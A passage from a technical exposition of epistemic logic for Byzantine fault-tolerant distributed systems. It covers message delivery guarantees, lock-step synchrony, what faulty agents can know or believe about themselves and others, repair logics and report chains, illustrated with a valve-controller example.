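Guarantees of this kind predate the epistemic analysis. The algorithm for unsigned messages in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" assumes that every message arrives as sent, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that "the absence of a message can be detected". Lamport and colleagues include the last assumption to stop a traitor from blocking a decision by staying silent.

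Schlögl and colleagues add similar guarantees to the model and prove that an agent's whole record can still be false. The earlier construction fails if the deceived agent has sent real messages through a fault, so they have to change it. Better communication helps agents detect each other's faults, but only on the assumption that the observer is correct.

### What each guarantee covers

Eventual delivery means that every message an agent really sends, even through a fault, eventually reaches its recipient. If the environment's record contains gsend(*i*, *j*, μ, *id*), or a faulty action fake(*i*, gsend(*i*, *j*, μ, *id*) ↦ *A*) for any *A*, it must also contain the delivery grecv(*j*, *i*, μ, *id*) at some time. The guarantee does not cover imagined messages, because nobody sent them. It also applies when the recipient is faulty, and Schlögl and colleagues consider this harmless because a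 faulty agent can ignore what it receives.

Time-bounded delivery limits how long a message can take to arrive on each channel. The limit can depend on the time of sending and on the message, since a picture may take longer than a single byte. If an agent sends a message at time *s* and the limit is δ, the environment may propose the delivery only in rounds that start no later than *s* + δ. The network may still lose the message, because the limit applies only to messages that arrive.

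Same-round delivery is the special case δ = 0, where a message arrives in the round the agent sends it or not at all. Adding eventual delivery guarantees that every message arrives in that round.

Broadcast means that an agent sends each message either to every agent, including itself, or to none. Schlögl and colleagues impose this rule on the agents' protocols, so it applies only to agents that are following them. A fault can still make agent 1 send DONE to agent 3 but not to agent 2. They describe this rule as software-based and mention a hardware-based version that also applies to faulty agents.

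| Guarantee | What it ensures | Does it cover messages sent through a fault? | How the model imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual delivery | Every message arrives at some time. | yes | by excluding whole runs |
| Time-bounded delivery | No message arrives after its limit. | yes | by limiting the environment's options |
| Same-round delivery | No message arrives after the round of sending. | yes | by limiting the environment's options |
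| Broadcast | A message goes to all agents or to none. | no | by limiting the agents' protocols |

None of these guarantees prevents false events. If agent 1 imagines receiving OPEN, the network has delivered nothing, so it has not delivered anything late or to the wrong agent.

The lock-step synchronous model combines all of this. Correct agents act only in synced rounds, they broadcast every message, and every real message arrives in the round in which it is sent. A correct agent's message therefore reaches everyone in that round. A message that an agent sends through a fault also arrives in the same round, but it may have only one recipient.

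### Combining assumptions without breaking them

The method for building such models comes from a thesis by Schlögl (2020), *An Extension framework for epistemic reasoning in Byzantine distributed systems*, which also covers agents with coordinated actions. Each assumption is an "extension" of the basic model that specifies the protocols allowed for the agents and the environment, the allowed initial states, the filters used in each round, and the admitted runs.

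To combine two extensions, one keeps only the protocols, initial states and runs that both allow, and applies their filters one after the other. The extensions are compatible if at least one system meets all the requirements and has a run. For the lock-step model, Schlögl and colleagues prove compatibility with a system in which the environment never does anything and the agents' protocols permit only a tick. No agent ever receives go, so nothing happens and no guarantee fails.

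Compatibility is not enough, because one extension's filter can delete something that another extension relies on. The synchronous filter deletes every go if some agent has no system event. The delivery filter deletes real deliveries that have no matching message. Leaving broadcast aside, suppose agent 2's protocol requires it to send OPEN to agent 1. The adversary picks go(1), go(2) and the delivery of OPEN, but no system event for agent 3.

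If the delivery filter comes first, it keeps the delivery, because agent 2 is about to send OPEN and has received go. The synchronous filter then deletes go(1) and go(2) because agent 3 has no system event. Agent 2 no longer has permission to act, so it sends nothing, but the delivery remains. Agent 1 would receive a real message that nobody sent, which the model forbids.

If the synchronous filter comes first, it deletes both go events. The delivery filter then removes the delivery of OPEN, which now has no sender. This order is safe because the synchronous filter does not depend on deliveries, so removing them later cannot change its result.

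Schlögl and colleagues define the lock-step model without a limit *f* on the number of faulty agents. A filter enforcing such a limit would presumably have to come before the other two. If it came later, it might delete sleep(3) to keep the number of faults down, leaving agent 3 with no system event in a round that had looked synced.

Some assumptions still hold after any filter is applied. Schlögl and colleagues call an assumption downward closed if removing events or actions from an acceptable round always leaves an acceptable round. Same-round delivery has this property, since deleting one delivery cannot make another late. Broadcast lacks it, because deleting one copy of a message leaves the broadcast incomplete. The broadcast assumption still holds after filtering in the lock-step model, because the filter for actions removes either all or none of an agent's actions in a round.

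### Real messages from a faulty agent

The intervention Fake keeps faulty actions unchanged, so if a fault made agent 1 send a real message to agent 3 in the original run, agent 1 also sends it in the modified run.

Without delivery guarantees, this is not a problem, because the environment can lose the message. If delivery is only guaranteed eventually, the environment can hold the message until after time *t*, so agent 3 can still stay in its initial state for as long as the lemma requires, but a short time limit on delivery would rule this out.

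The construction fails in the lock-step model because the message has to reach agent 3 in the same round, and no fault in the model can keep a real delivery out of the recipient's log. If the message is delivered, agent 3 logs it and is no longer in its initial state. A run without the delivery violates eventual delivery and does not belong to *R*, so agent 1 need not consider it possible.

The problem arises only if agent 1 has already sent something through a fault in the original run. A correct controller has no faulty actions to copy, so Fake works on it unmodified in the lock-step model. The repair is needed to prove the limits on knowledge for all runs, including those in which the agent has already misbehaved.

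### Making every faulty action imaginary

Schlögl and colleagues replace Fake with a new intervention, BPFake, which keeps what the agent recorded but removes what it did:

| Original round | Under Fake | Under BPFake |
|---|---|---|
| a false event fake(*i*, *E*) | fake(*i*, *E*) | fake(*i*, *E*) |
| a faulty action fake(*i*, *A* ↦ *A*′) | fake(*i*, *A* ↦ *A*′) | fake(*i*, noop ↦ *A*′) |

The agent's log stays the same because only *A*′ enters it. BPFake otherwise works like the version of Fake described earlier, except for a small technical difference. The earlier version added fail(*i*) to every round, whereas Schlögl and colleagues make the agent hibernate in each round in which it originally received neither go nor sleep. Like fail(*i*), hibernating leaves no log entry and makes the agent faulty.

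Suppose all three agents at the plant receive go in round ½ and have nothing to do but tick. In the same round, a fault makes agent 1 send agent 3 a copy of DONE with the identifier 1350, although the valve is closed, and agent 1 records nothing about it. The table shows this round and the two ways of modifying it, with agents 2 and 3 frozen by CFreeze.

| Record | Original round | Modified with Fake | Modified with BPFake |
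|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | go(1); go(2); go(3); a tick by each agent; fake(1, gsend(1, 3, DONE, 1350) ↦ noop); grecv(3, 1, DONE, 1350) | sleep(1); fake(1, noop ↦ tick); fake(1, gsend(1, 3, DONE, 1350) ↦ noop) | sleep(1); fake(1, noop ↦ tick); fail(1) |
| Agent 1 | tick | tick | tick |
| Agent 2 | tick | no entry | no entry |
| Agent 3 | tick; recv(1, DONE) | no entry | no entry |
| Do all real messages arrive? | yes | no | yes, since there are none |

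Under BPFake, the secret message becomes fake(1, noop ↦ noop), which is fail(1). Agent 1 previously sent the message without recording it, but now it does nothing and records nothing. If it had sent DONE while recording that it closed the valve, BPFake would have removed the message and kept the false entry.

Broadcast gives the controller one more entry to check. Suppose it correctly opens the valve and broadcasts DONE. Since a broadcast includes its sender, the log contains an entry for sending DONE and another for receiving its own copy in the same round. The second entry does not confirm that the message went out. Receiving the copy is an event like any other, so BPFake replaces it with a false one, and the log still matches.

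### The lock-step lemma

The Lock-step Synchronous Brain-in-the-Vat Lemma has the same form and the same conditions on the agents as the earlier versions, but its proof uses BPFake in place of Fake. For any run of a lock-step system and any time *t* > 0, it gives a modified run in which agent *i* has the same local history up to time *t* and all other agents are still in their initial states. Up to time *t* in this run, everything that happens to agent *i* is a fault, and no agent acts by following its protocol.

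The proof must also show that the modified run is possible under each guarantee. Eventual and same-round delivery apply to messages that some agent really sent, and BPFake has removed all of these. Broadcast restricts only what the agents' protocols may propose, and no agent carries out any of these proposals. The synchronous rules hold for the same reasons as before.

In the modified run, nobody sends any messages, so the network loses none and the communication guarantees hold trivially. For the same reason, hardware-based broadcast would not help either, even though it constrains faulty agents.

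The run must keep obeying the guarantees after time *t*. Schlögl and colleagues state the lemma for every continuation that follows the rules for single rounds. This is slightly too broad, because some of these continuations lose a message that an agent sends later. The conclusions about knowledge need only one acceptable continuation, and one always exists. Gullible agents are also delayable, so every agent can be made to skip every round after time *t*. Then no agent sends anything, and no message is lost.

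Agents in a lock-step system therefore face the same limits on knowledge as synchronous agents, including the additional limit that applies when two or more agents can be faulty.

### What a missing message reveals

Better communication lets agents learn from silence. Schlögl and colleagues prove this with a protocol in which every agent broadcasts at least one message whenever it acts. At the plant, each agent might broadcast HERE in every synced round.

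Suppose that agent 2 hibernates in round ½ while agents 1 and 3 receive go. Agent 1 records a tick, its own broadcast, and the arrival of HERE from itself and from agent 3. It records nothing from agent 2. Now take any point at which agent 1 has the same log and is correct:

1. Agent 1 really received its own message, so it really broadcast in that round. A correct agent acts only in synced rounds, so the round was synced.
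2. Every correct agent receives go in a synced round, and the protocol then makes it broadcast HERE.
3. Every real message arrives in the round of sending, and a correct agent records everything that it receives. Agent 1 would therefore have recorded a message from agent 2 if agent 2 had been correct.
4. Agent 2 is therefore faulty.

Schlögl and colleagues use hope to state the result that some lock-step system has a run in which *H*<sub>1</sub> faulty<sub>2</sub> is true at some time. As stated, this claim is weak, since agent 1 would have the same hope if it were faulty itself. But their argument covers every look-alike point at which agent 1 is correct, so it establishes the belief *B*<sub>1</sub> faulty<sub>2</sub>.

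Agent 1 does not know that agent 2 is faulty, because agent 1 has the same log in a brain-in-a-vat run where agent 2 is correct. In that run, agent 1 sleeps through the round and imagines the tick, its own broadcast and both deliveries. Agent 2 sends nothing because its turn has not come.

If at most one agent can be faulty, agent 1 learns from the silence that agent 3 is correct, just as it would from an impossible message from agent 2. But agent 1 still does not know whether any of the messages in its log really came from agent 3, because it may have imagined them all.

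Asynchronous agents can also detect faults in others, but only from messages that arrive, since a missing message may just be late. *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* proves that an agent believes the sender to be faulty if it records a message that the sender's protocol does not permit under any local history. An example is an OPEN from the pump station. A message that is wrong only in the circumstances, such as an OPEN from agent 2 while the tank is empty, does not qualify.

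Same-round delivery makes detection quick but is not necessary. If messages carried the number of the synced round and had to arrive within *D* rounds, an agent could wait for *D* further ticks before concluding that a sender had failed. This works because, if the agent is correct, at least *D* rounds must have passed by then.

A faulty agent can also avoid detection. If agent 2 sleeps through a round but a fault sends HERE to everyone, nobody notices the fault. If the fault sends HERE only to agent 1, then agent 3 believes that agent 2 is faulty, while agent 1 does not. Agent 3 can report the missing message, but agent 1 can then conclude only that, if agent 1 itself is correct, agent 2 or agent 3 is faulty. The algorithm by Lamport and colleagues does not try to determine who has failed. A lieutenant who receives no order treats the missing order as "retreat".

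Once an agent believes that another agent is faulty, it needs fewer reports from the rest. *A Sufficient Condition* shows that in asynchronous systems, an agent normally needs reports along more than *f* chains that have no agents in common. If it already believes that the agents in a set *F* are faulty, more than *f* − |*F*| such chains are enough, provided that they avoid *F*. In the plant with two tank monitors, agents 2 and 4, and *f* = 1, agent 1 originally needed an OPEN from both to believe that the tank had been full. Once agent 2's silence has made agent 1 believe that agent 2 is faulty, an OPEN from agent 4 is enough. The reasoning does not depend on timing, so it also works in a lock-step system.

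The paper turns this into an algorithm for computing which agents to distrust. The agent starts with those it has directly observed to be faulty and those that have reported their own faults. It then adds any agent reported as faulty through enough separate chains. Each addition may lower the number of chains needed for the next, so the agent repeats this step until it has no one left to add. In a lock-step system, it could also start with agents that have fallen silent.

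### What agents can know, believe and hope in each system

The table compares the three kinds of system from the point of view of a gullible agent 1, when at least one agent may be faulty and the other agents can be kept idle. The lock-step column assumes that every agent broadcasts in every synced round. "Believed" means that agent 1 has the belief if its log contains the right evidence. Agent 1 also hopes for whatever it believes, and if it is faulty, it hopes for everything.

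| Statement | Asynchronous | Synchronous | Lock-step synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's log contains a certain entry. | known | known | known |
| A recorded action or event correctly occurred. | believed, never known | believed, never known | believed, never known |
| Agent 1 is correct. | believed, never known | believed, never known | believed, never known |
| Agent 1 is faulty. | sometimes known | sometimes known | sometimes known |
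| Exactly *k* ≥ 1 synced rounds have passed. | not believed | believed, never known | believed, never known |
| Another agent is faulty. | believed after an impossible message, never known | believed after an impossible message, never known | believed after an impossible or a missing message, never known |
| Another agent is correct. | sometimes known if *f* = 1, never if *f* ≥ 2 | sometimes known if *f* = 1, never if *f* ≥ 2 | sometimes known if *f* = 1, never if *f* ≥ 2 |
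| A single report from another agent is true. | agent 1 believes that the sender hopes so | agent 1 believes that the sender hopes so | agent 1 believes that the sender hopes so |

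## What can an agent still find out about itself?

An agent cannot know that it is correct, or that anything in its log correctly occurred, even with a good clock or a good network. It does know what its log contains, what it knows and does not know, and in some cases that it is faulty. Knowing that it is faulty is the most useful of these in practice, because it gives the agent a reason to start a repair.

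### Two kinds of introspection

In epistemic logic, "introspection" refers to two axioms:

*K*<sub>i</sub>φ → *K*<sub>i</sub>*K*<sub>i</sub>φ and ¬*K*<sub>i</sub>φ → *K*<sub>i</sub>¬*K*<sub>i</sub>φ.

Under the introspection axioms, an agent always knows whether it knows φ. In everyday use, "introspection" means something closer to reliable access to what one has done and perceived. Byzantine faults take away that access but do not affect the axioms.

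To see why, suppose agent 1 has the local history *h*. Its look-alike points are all the points where it has this history, so the set is the same whichever of them is the actual one. If φ is true at all of them, agent 1 knows φ at all of them, and therefore knows that it knows φ. If φ is false at even one of them, agent 1 knows φ at none of them, and therefore knows that it does not know φ. This argument doesn't depend on how *h* came about, so Fruzsa can use the standard axioms for Byzantine agents without changing them.

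The deceived controller therefore has perfect introspection by the logician's standard. It does not know that it opened the valve, but it knows that it does not know.

### Why an agent always knows what it has recorded

Fruzsa calls a statement localized for an agent if its truth depends only on that agent's local history. An agent always knows whether such a statement is true. The main example is rec<sub>i</sub>(*o*), the statement that agent *i* has recorded the action or event *o*:

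1. Suppose that *o* is in agent *i*'s local history *r*<sub>i</sub>(*t*).
2. At any look-alike point, given by a run *r*′ and a time *t*′, the agent has the same history, so *o* is in *r*′<sub>i</sub>(*t*′) too.
3. Therefore rec<sub>i</sub>(*o*) is true at every look-alike point, which means that *K*<sub>i</sub> rec<sub>i</sub>(*o*) is true.

If *o* is not in the history, the same argument shows that the agent knows it has not recorded *o*. The proof does not depend on whether *o* took place, so it also holds for forged entries.

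An agent's log only grows, so the agent also knows the order of its entries and what the log contained at each earlier stage. Since it has the same protocol in all runs, it can work out which actions the protocol permitted at each stage and compare them with the actions it recorded.

### A log that no correct agent could have

The valve controller's protocol permits no second opening once the log contains one. Suppose that the log contains three entries after the initial state:

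| Entry | Contents | What the protocol required just before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | recv(2, OPEN) | do nothing |
| 2 | open valve; send(3, DONE) | open the valve and send DONE |
| 3 | open valve | do nothing |

If agent 1 were correct at some look-alike point, the third entry would not have come from a fault there, so agent 1 would have opened the valve by following its protocol. But its protocol did not permit an opening at that stage. Agent 1 is therefore faulty at every look-alike point, so it knows that it is faulty. Fruzsa mentions this kind of comparison for asynchronous agents, and Schlögl and colleagues mention it for synchronous ones.

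The controller does not know what went wrong. A fault may have opened the valve again, closed it while recording an opening, or recorded an opening while the valve stayed still. In each case the controller can conclude that it is faulty, because even imagining the forbidden opening is a fault. An impossible message from another agent, by contrast, supports only a belief that the sender is faulty.

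The protocol depends only on the log, so it forbade opening the valve again even if the opening recorded in the second entry never happened.

The conclusion is certain in the model partly because no fault in the model can make an agent misread its log or forget its protocol. A real controller runs its self-check on hardware that can fail, so it might raise a false alarm, although a controller whose self-check gives a wrong result is arguably faulty anyway.

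Other logs also reveal faults. The following two examples are inferences from the rules of the models, and the papers do not discuss them.

- **An empty entry.** If the controller has recorded OPEN and the next entry is empty, the entry cannot come from a go, because the controller had something to do. It must come from sleep, which is a fault.
- **A missed round.** In the lock-step system where every agent broadcasts HERE in each synced round, suppose that agent 2 hibernates through a round while agents 1 and 3 are active. Agent 2 still receives their messages, so it records two HEREs and no tick. If agent 2 were correct, the missing tick would mean that the round was not synced, and agents 1 and 3 would both have sent their messages through faults. With *f* = 1 this is impossible, so agent 2 knows that it is faulty.

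In general, an agent knows it is faulty exactly when no possible run gives a correct agent the same log. It can never know it is correct, because any log could also belong to a brain in a vat, so no self-check can rule out a fault.

### Faults that leave no sign

Many faults produce a log that a correct agent could also have. The table shows what the asynchronous controller can discover from each fault alone.

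| What happens to agent 1 | What it adds to its log | Can it discover the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| It suffers fail(1). | nothing | no |
| It hibernates and nothing else happens to it. | nothing | no, because a slow agent has the same log |
| It imagines receiving OPEN from agent 2. | recv(2, OPEN) | no |
| It has recorded OPEN and imagines opening the valve and sending DONE. | the entry its protocol required | no |
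| It closes the valve and records nothing. | nothing | no |
| It has recorded OPEN but sleeps, and nothing else happens to it. | an empty entry | yes |
| It opens the valve through a fault after an earlier recorded opening, and records this. | an opening its protocol forbade | yes |

An intruder who knows the protocol can avoid the faults in the last two rows, so self-checks seem better suited to detecting breakdowns than sabotage.

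### Can an agent know that it did not do something?

Suppose the controller's log shows no fault and has no entry for closing the valve. The controller might then seem to know, at least, that it did not close the valve.

The controller knows that it did not correctly close the valve, in the technical sense, because a correct occurrence always leaves an entry and it knows there is none. But it cannot rule out that it closed the valve through a fault. The papers do not state this result, but it follows from Fruzsa's definitions, which include faulty actions that leave no record.

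Take the controller's brain-in-a-vat run for the current log, and add the fault fake(1, close valve ↦ noop) to round ½:

1. The environment may issue the extra fault, because agent 1 is gullible and any set of compatible faults can replace its real events.
2. The filtering phase does not remove the fault, because agent 1 was already faulty and the number of faulty agents stays the same.
3. Agent 1's log does not change, because the fault leaves no entry.
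4. Agent 1 has now closed the valve.

Agent 1 cannot tell this run from the actual one, so it does not know that it never closed the valve. The argument also works in lock-step systems, because closing the valve is an internal action and no other agent has to record anything. A secret message would be harder to add, since it would have to reach its recipient in the same round.

The next table gives the controller's position on any internal action, such as opening or closing the valve, if its log reveals no fault.

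| Statement about the action | If the log contains an entry for it | If the log contains no entry for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 recorded it. | known to be true | known to be false |
| It correctly occurred for agent 1. | believed to be true, not known | known to be false |
| Agent 1 did it, by protocol or through a fault. | believed to be true, not known | believed to be false, not known |

The beliefs in the last row are reasonable, because a correct agent does only what its protocol permits and records everything it does. But an investigator who has only the controller's log cannot rule out that the controller closed the valve.

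### Repairing a faulty agent

Many fault-tolerant systems leave faulty agents as they are and rely on having enough correct ones. This can stop working once more than *f* agents have failed. The 2024 logic by van Ditmarsch and colleagues is meant for systems that find faulty agents, repair them and let them rejoin.

In this logic, the designer gives each agent an update formula. After the update, the agent is correct in exactly those worlds where its formula was true beforehand. For an agent *a* that repairs itself, the formula is

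¬*H*<sub>a</sub>⊥ ∨ (φ ∧ *K*<sub>a</sub>*H*<sub>a</sub>⊥).

*H*<sub>a</sub>⊥ means that *a* is faulty, so the part before ∨ keeps the agent correct if it already was. The part after ∨ makes the agent correct if it knows that it is faulty and an optional further condition φ holds, such as having a spare part available.

In a Byzantine system, no agent can know that another is faulty, so a repair rule that waited for such knowledge would be useless. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also consider repairs based on belief. If *f* + 1 agents believe that *a* is faulty, at least one of them is correct, so *a* is faulty. This can help when *a* has not noticed its own fault.

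The logic has three kinds of update:

- A public update leaves no uncertainty about which repair rule the system applied.
- A private update can leave other agents unsure whether a repair took place.
- An update with factual change also corrects the data an agent has stored.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also describe a fail-safe update with the formula *K*<sub>a</sub>*H*<sub>a</sub>⊥. It repairs an agent that knows it is faulty and makes any other agent stop, so that a later update can restart it. This is drastic because a correct agent never knows that it is faulty, so it would always have to stop.

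### One repair, step by step

Their most detailed example is a sender that transmits data packets over an unreliable channel. The sender repeats each packet until the receiver acknowledges it. Each packet carries a bit that alternates between 0 and 1 from one packet to the next, so the receiver can tell a new packet from a repeat.

The receiver stores the bit it expects next, *q*, and a backup bit, *p*, which should always be the opposite of *q*. Suppose it has just stored a packet with bit 0, so *q* = 1 and *p* = 0. A fault then changes *q* to 0. Without a repair, the receiver would treat a repeat of the packet as new and store it again. But it can see that *p* = *q*, so it knows that it is faulty.

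The update makes the receiver correct and sets *q* to the opposite of *p*. It is private, so the sender cannot tell whether it took place.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Backup bit *p* | 0 | 0 |
| Expected bit *q* | 0 | 1 |
| Is the receiver correct? | no | yes |
| What does the receiver know about itself? | that it is faulty | that it is correct |
| Does the sender consider it possible that the receiver is faulty? | yes | yes |

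The receiver learns that it is correct, which no gullible agent can know in the models discussed so far. The example avoids this limit by assuming that the backup bit is reliable and that the receiver is faulty exactly when the two bits are equal. If a fault flipped both bits, they would still be opposites, and the receiver could not detect the fault.

The logic also assumes that the repair succeeds. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues designed the logic to check whether a repair rule has the intended effects, and they leave checking that a machine carries out the rule properly to other methods.

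### Correcting a stored value by asking again

Agents without a reliable backup can sometimes correct their stored data by comparing several messages. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each start with one secret and call each other to exchange all the values they hold. The agents share a clock and follow the rules, but one value in the whole run may change during transmission, so that the agent receiving it stores a false value.

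Suppose that *a* and *b* are the only agents, and that *b*'s secret is the bit 1. They call each other three times, and the error occurs in the second call.

| Call | Value that *a* receives | Values that *a* holds afterwards | Does *a* know the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no, because this call may have contained the error |
| 2 | 0 | 1 and 0 | no, because either call may have contained the error |
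| 3 | 1 | 1 | yes |

If the secret were 0, both the first and the third call would have contained an error, but there can be only one. Agent *a* therefore knows that the secret is 1 and deletes the 0. If the second call had also delivered a 1, *a* would have known the secret after two calls. With up to *f* errors, an agent needs *f* + 1 matching values, which can take 2*f* + 1 calls.

An agent that finds an error can also learn that other values are right. If *a* already had a value from a third agent when it received the conflicting values for *b*'s secret, it would know that the third agent's value was right, because the only possible error concerned *b*. Similarly, in the plant with *f* = 1, an agent that discovers its own fault learns that all the others are correct.

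Once *a* knows the secret, it keeps this knowledge and rejects any false value it receives later. This depends on how much *a* remembers. Cignarale and colleagues also consider agents that store only their last call with each of the other agents. Such an agent could receive the right value a thousand times and still have a conflict after one wrong value.

As in the Byzantine models, an agent always knows which values it holds, and it can hold the right value without knowing that it is right. But a gossiping agent can learn that its value is right by counting matching values, because it cannot be wrong about which calls it took part in. A Byzantine agent could have imagined all three calls, in which case the matching values would not be evidence. Cignarale and colleagues leave a full treatment of Byzantine agents to future work.

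## How can agents act together when none can know what happened?

Suppose the designer of the plant wants the controller to open the valve only if agent 2 really sent OPEN. Moses (2016) argues in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* that if a condition must hold whenever an agent performs an action, the agent must know that it holds when it acts. This is the knowledge of preconditions principle. No agent in a Byzantine system can know that anyone sent OPEN, so the controller could never open the valve. Yet engineers have built working Byzantine protocols since the 1980s, and agents in them act on each other's reports all the time.

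### Why an agent must know its preconditions

Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers with good credit. Alice has plenty of money, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and refuses to pay. The specification mentions only Alice's account, not what the machine knows. But a machine that paid Alice in this state would also pay a customer without credit, because it could not tell the two apart.

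The general proof has the same form. It applies to actions that Moses calls "conscious", meaning that an agent's local history alone determines whether it performs them. If the agent acts without knowing φ, there is a point where it has the same local history but φ is false. The agent acts there too, so φ is not a necessary condition for the action.

In the Byzantine model, an agent also needs a go from the environment before it can follow its protocol, and it cannot tell from its history whether it will get one. The argument about the valve still works. We take the working run up to the moment before the opening and replace this part with the corresponding brain-in-a-vat run. The environment can next choose the same events as in the original run, including go(1). Agent 1 then really opens the valve, as its protocol requires, although nobody sent OPEN. Any protocol that ever lets the controller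 open the valve therefore breaks the requirement in some run. Fruzsa concludes that with simple preconditions like this one, agents would typically take no action at all.

The controller could still act on conditions about its own log, such as having recorded OPEN, because it always knows whether they hold. But the designer cares about what happened at the tank, and a log entry does not guarantee that the recorded event happened.

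### Requirements that apply only to correct agents

In the run that breaks the requirement, agent 1 is faulty. The designer can therefore settle for a weaker requirement, that a *correct* controller opens the valve only if φ holds. Let "open" stand for the statement that the controller opens the valve. The requirement changes from open → φ to

correct<sub>1</sub> ∧ open → φ, which is equivalent to open → (correct<sub>1</sub> → φ).

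The precondition for opening the valve is now correct<sub>1</sub> → φ. By Moses's principle, the controller must know this conditional, and believing φ is defined as knowing it. The principle therefore still holds, but the controller can now meet its requirement, because as soon as it records OPEN, it believes that agent 2 sent the message.

Since a correct agent's beliefs are true, a correct controller that acts on its beliefs always satisfies the requirement. Kuznets traces this solution to a 1988 paper by Moses. Since faulty agents hope for everything, every agent hopes for φ when it acts.

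A deceived controller may still open the valve for no reason. The specification permits this, so the designer must ensure the plant can cope with up to *f* agents doing this.

### Can others tell an agent what it did?

An agent that cannot trust its own log cannot come to know what it did by asking other agents, however many it asks, because a fault can forge their answers too.

Confirmations do not add to agent 1's beliefs about its recorded actions either, since it already believes every entry in its log. Testimony is more useful when it contradicts the log. The papers do not discuss this case, but its outcome follows from the definitions.

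Suppose a fault makes agent 1 send DONE to agents 2 and 3 without recording it. Agents 2 and 3 follow a protocol of reporting every DONE back to its sender, and *f* = 1.

- **One report arrives.** If agent 1 is correct, it never sent DONE, so the report is false. Agent 1 therefore believes that the agent reporting it is faulty.
- **Both reports arrive.** If agent 1 were correct, both reports would be real, and at least one would come from a correct agent that really received DONE. Agent 1 would then have sent DONE and recorded it, but its log has no such entry. Agent 1 therefore knows that it is faulty.

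Even in the second case, agent 1 does not know that it sent DONE, because it may have imagined both reports. The other agents can prove to an agent that it is faulty, but they cannot make it know what it did.

### How much a report is worth

Kuznets works out what a recipient can learn from a message reporting φ. If the sender *j* is correct, it believed φ when it sent the message. If *j* is faulty, it could have sent the message in any circumstances, so the recipient learns nothing. With ⊤ for a statement that is always true, the two cases together give

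(correct<sub>j</sub> → *B*<sub>j</sub>φ) ∧ (¬correct<sub>j</sub> → ⊤),

which is equivalent to *H*<sub>j</sub>φ. The content of the message is therefore exactly that the sender hopes φ.

For this to work, *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* requires that *j*'s protocol permit the message only when *j* believes φ. It also requires that φ stay true once it is true, since the message may take a long time to arrive. "The valve has opened" meets this second condition, but "the valve is open" does not, because the valve may close before the message arrives.

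To infer φ from the senders' hopes, the recipient needs *f* + 1 senders, so that at least one is correct. Kuznets derives this rule in the logic of knowledge and hope, formalizing engineers' practice of waiting for *f* + 1 confirmations.

The table applies this to the plant with two tank monitors, agents 2 and 4, and *f* = 1. Agent 1 believes the tank has been full if no single faulty agent among the others could have produced agent 1's log while the tank stayed below full.

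| What agent 1 has recorded | Could one other faulty agent have caused this? | Does agent 1 believe that the tank has been full? |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN from agent 2 | yes, agent 2 | no |
| OPEN from agent 2, twice | yes, agent 2 | no |
| OPEN from agent 2, and a report from agent 3 that it also received OPEN from agent 2 | yes, agent 2 | no |
| OPEN from agents 2 and 4 | no | yes |

In the third row, two agents report to agent 1, but both reports depend on agent 2. So when messages pass through several agents, counting the agents that deliver them is not enough.

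### Chains that pass through a faulty agent

Suppose agent 2 can reach agent 1 only through agent 3. Agent 2 notices that the tank is full and sends FULL to agent 3, which passes the message on. Kuznets and colleagues prove that a correct agent can hope that a distant event occurred only if a chain of messages leads from the event to that agent and every agent on the chain is still correct when it sends the message, though it may fail afterwards.

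The proof rewrites the run again, but this time agent 1 stays correct. It sorts the other agents into three groups at each time, because an agent can change groups during the run.

| Group | Who belongs to it | What it does in the rewritten run |
|---|---|---|
| reliable causal cone | agents with a chain of correct agents leading to agent 1 | the same as before, except that it receives nothing from the silent masses |
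| fault buffer | faulty agents with any chain leading to agent 1 | sends the same messages as before, but through faults |
| silent masses | everyone else | nothing |

If agent 3 is already faulty when it passes on FULL, it belongs to the fault buffer. Agent 2 can reach agent 1 only through agent 3, so agent 2 belongs to the silent masses. In the rewritten run, agent 2 does nothing and agent 3 sends FULL because of a fault. Agent 1 is correct and receives the same message, but the tank was never full. So in the original run, agent 1 does not hope that the tank was full, even though agent 3 passed on a true report.

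Unlike a brain-in-a-vat run, this run rules out belief and hope as well as knowledge, because agent 1 is correct in it.

### The multipede

One chain of correct agents is necessary but not enough. Suppose nobody at the plant fails, so the chain from agent 2 through agent 3 consists of correct agents. Adding fail(3) to the first round gives a second run in which agent 3 is faulty but every log is the same. Agent 1 cannot rule out this second run, and because the chain is unreliable there, it cannot rule out that the tank was never full.

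Agent 1 therefore needs a reliable chain in every run that it cannot rule out, although the chain may differ between runs. Kuznets and colleagues call this structure a multipede. Their definition is too broad because it covers every run in which the agent has the same log, including brain-in-a-vat runs, in which nothing happened. It should cover only the runs in which the agent is correct, because hope depends only on those.

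Kuznets and colleagues also give a condition that every multipede meets. Let Byz be the set of agents in the fault buffer. For any set *S* of *f* − |Byz| further agents that does not include the recipient, some witness of the event must have a chain to the recipient that avoids all the agents in Byz and *S*.

If *f* = 1 and nobody has failed, there must be a chain that avoids agent 2, a chain that avoids agent 3, and so on for each of the others. The single chain through agent 3 does not meet this condition. If agent 4 also notices the full tank and reports directly to agent 1, the condition holds, since each of the two chains avoids every agent on the other.

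Meeting the condition does not guarantee a multipede. In an example from the paper, *f* = 2 and two investigators each send a report to a decision-maker through three aides. One of each investigator's aides is faulty and passes on a false version, while the other four aides pass on the true one. The condition holds because the two faulty aides reach the limit and some chains avoid both of them.

But the decision-maker does not know who is faulty. The aides may all be honest and the investigators lying, with each investigator giving a false version to two aides and the true one to the third. The majority version would then be false. The decision-maker can rule this out only if the protocol would make an honest aide behave differently after receiving such a report. For this reason, Kuznets and colleagues conjecture that any sufficient condition for a multipede must depend on the protocol.

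### Counting separate chains

*A Sufficient Condition* avoids this difficulty with a stricter test that an agent can apply to its own log. The test requires more than *f* chains that have no agents in common.

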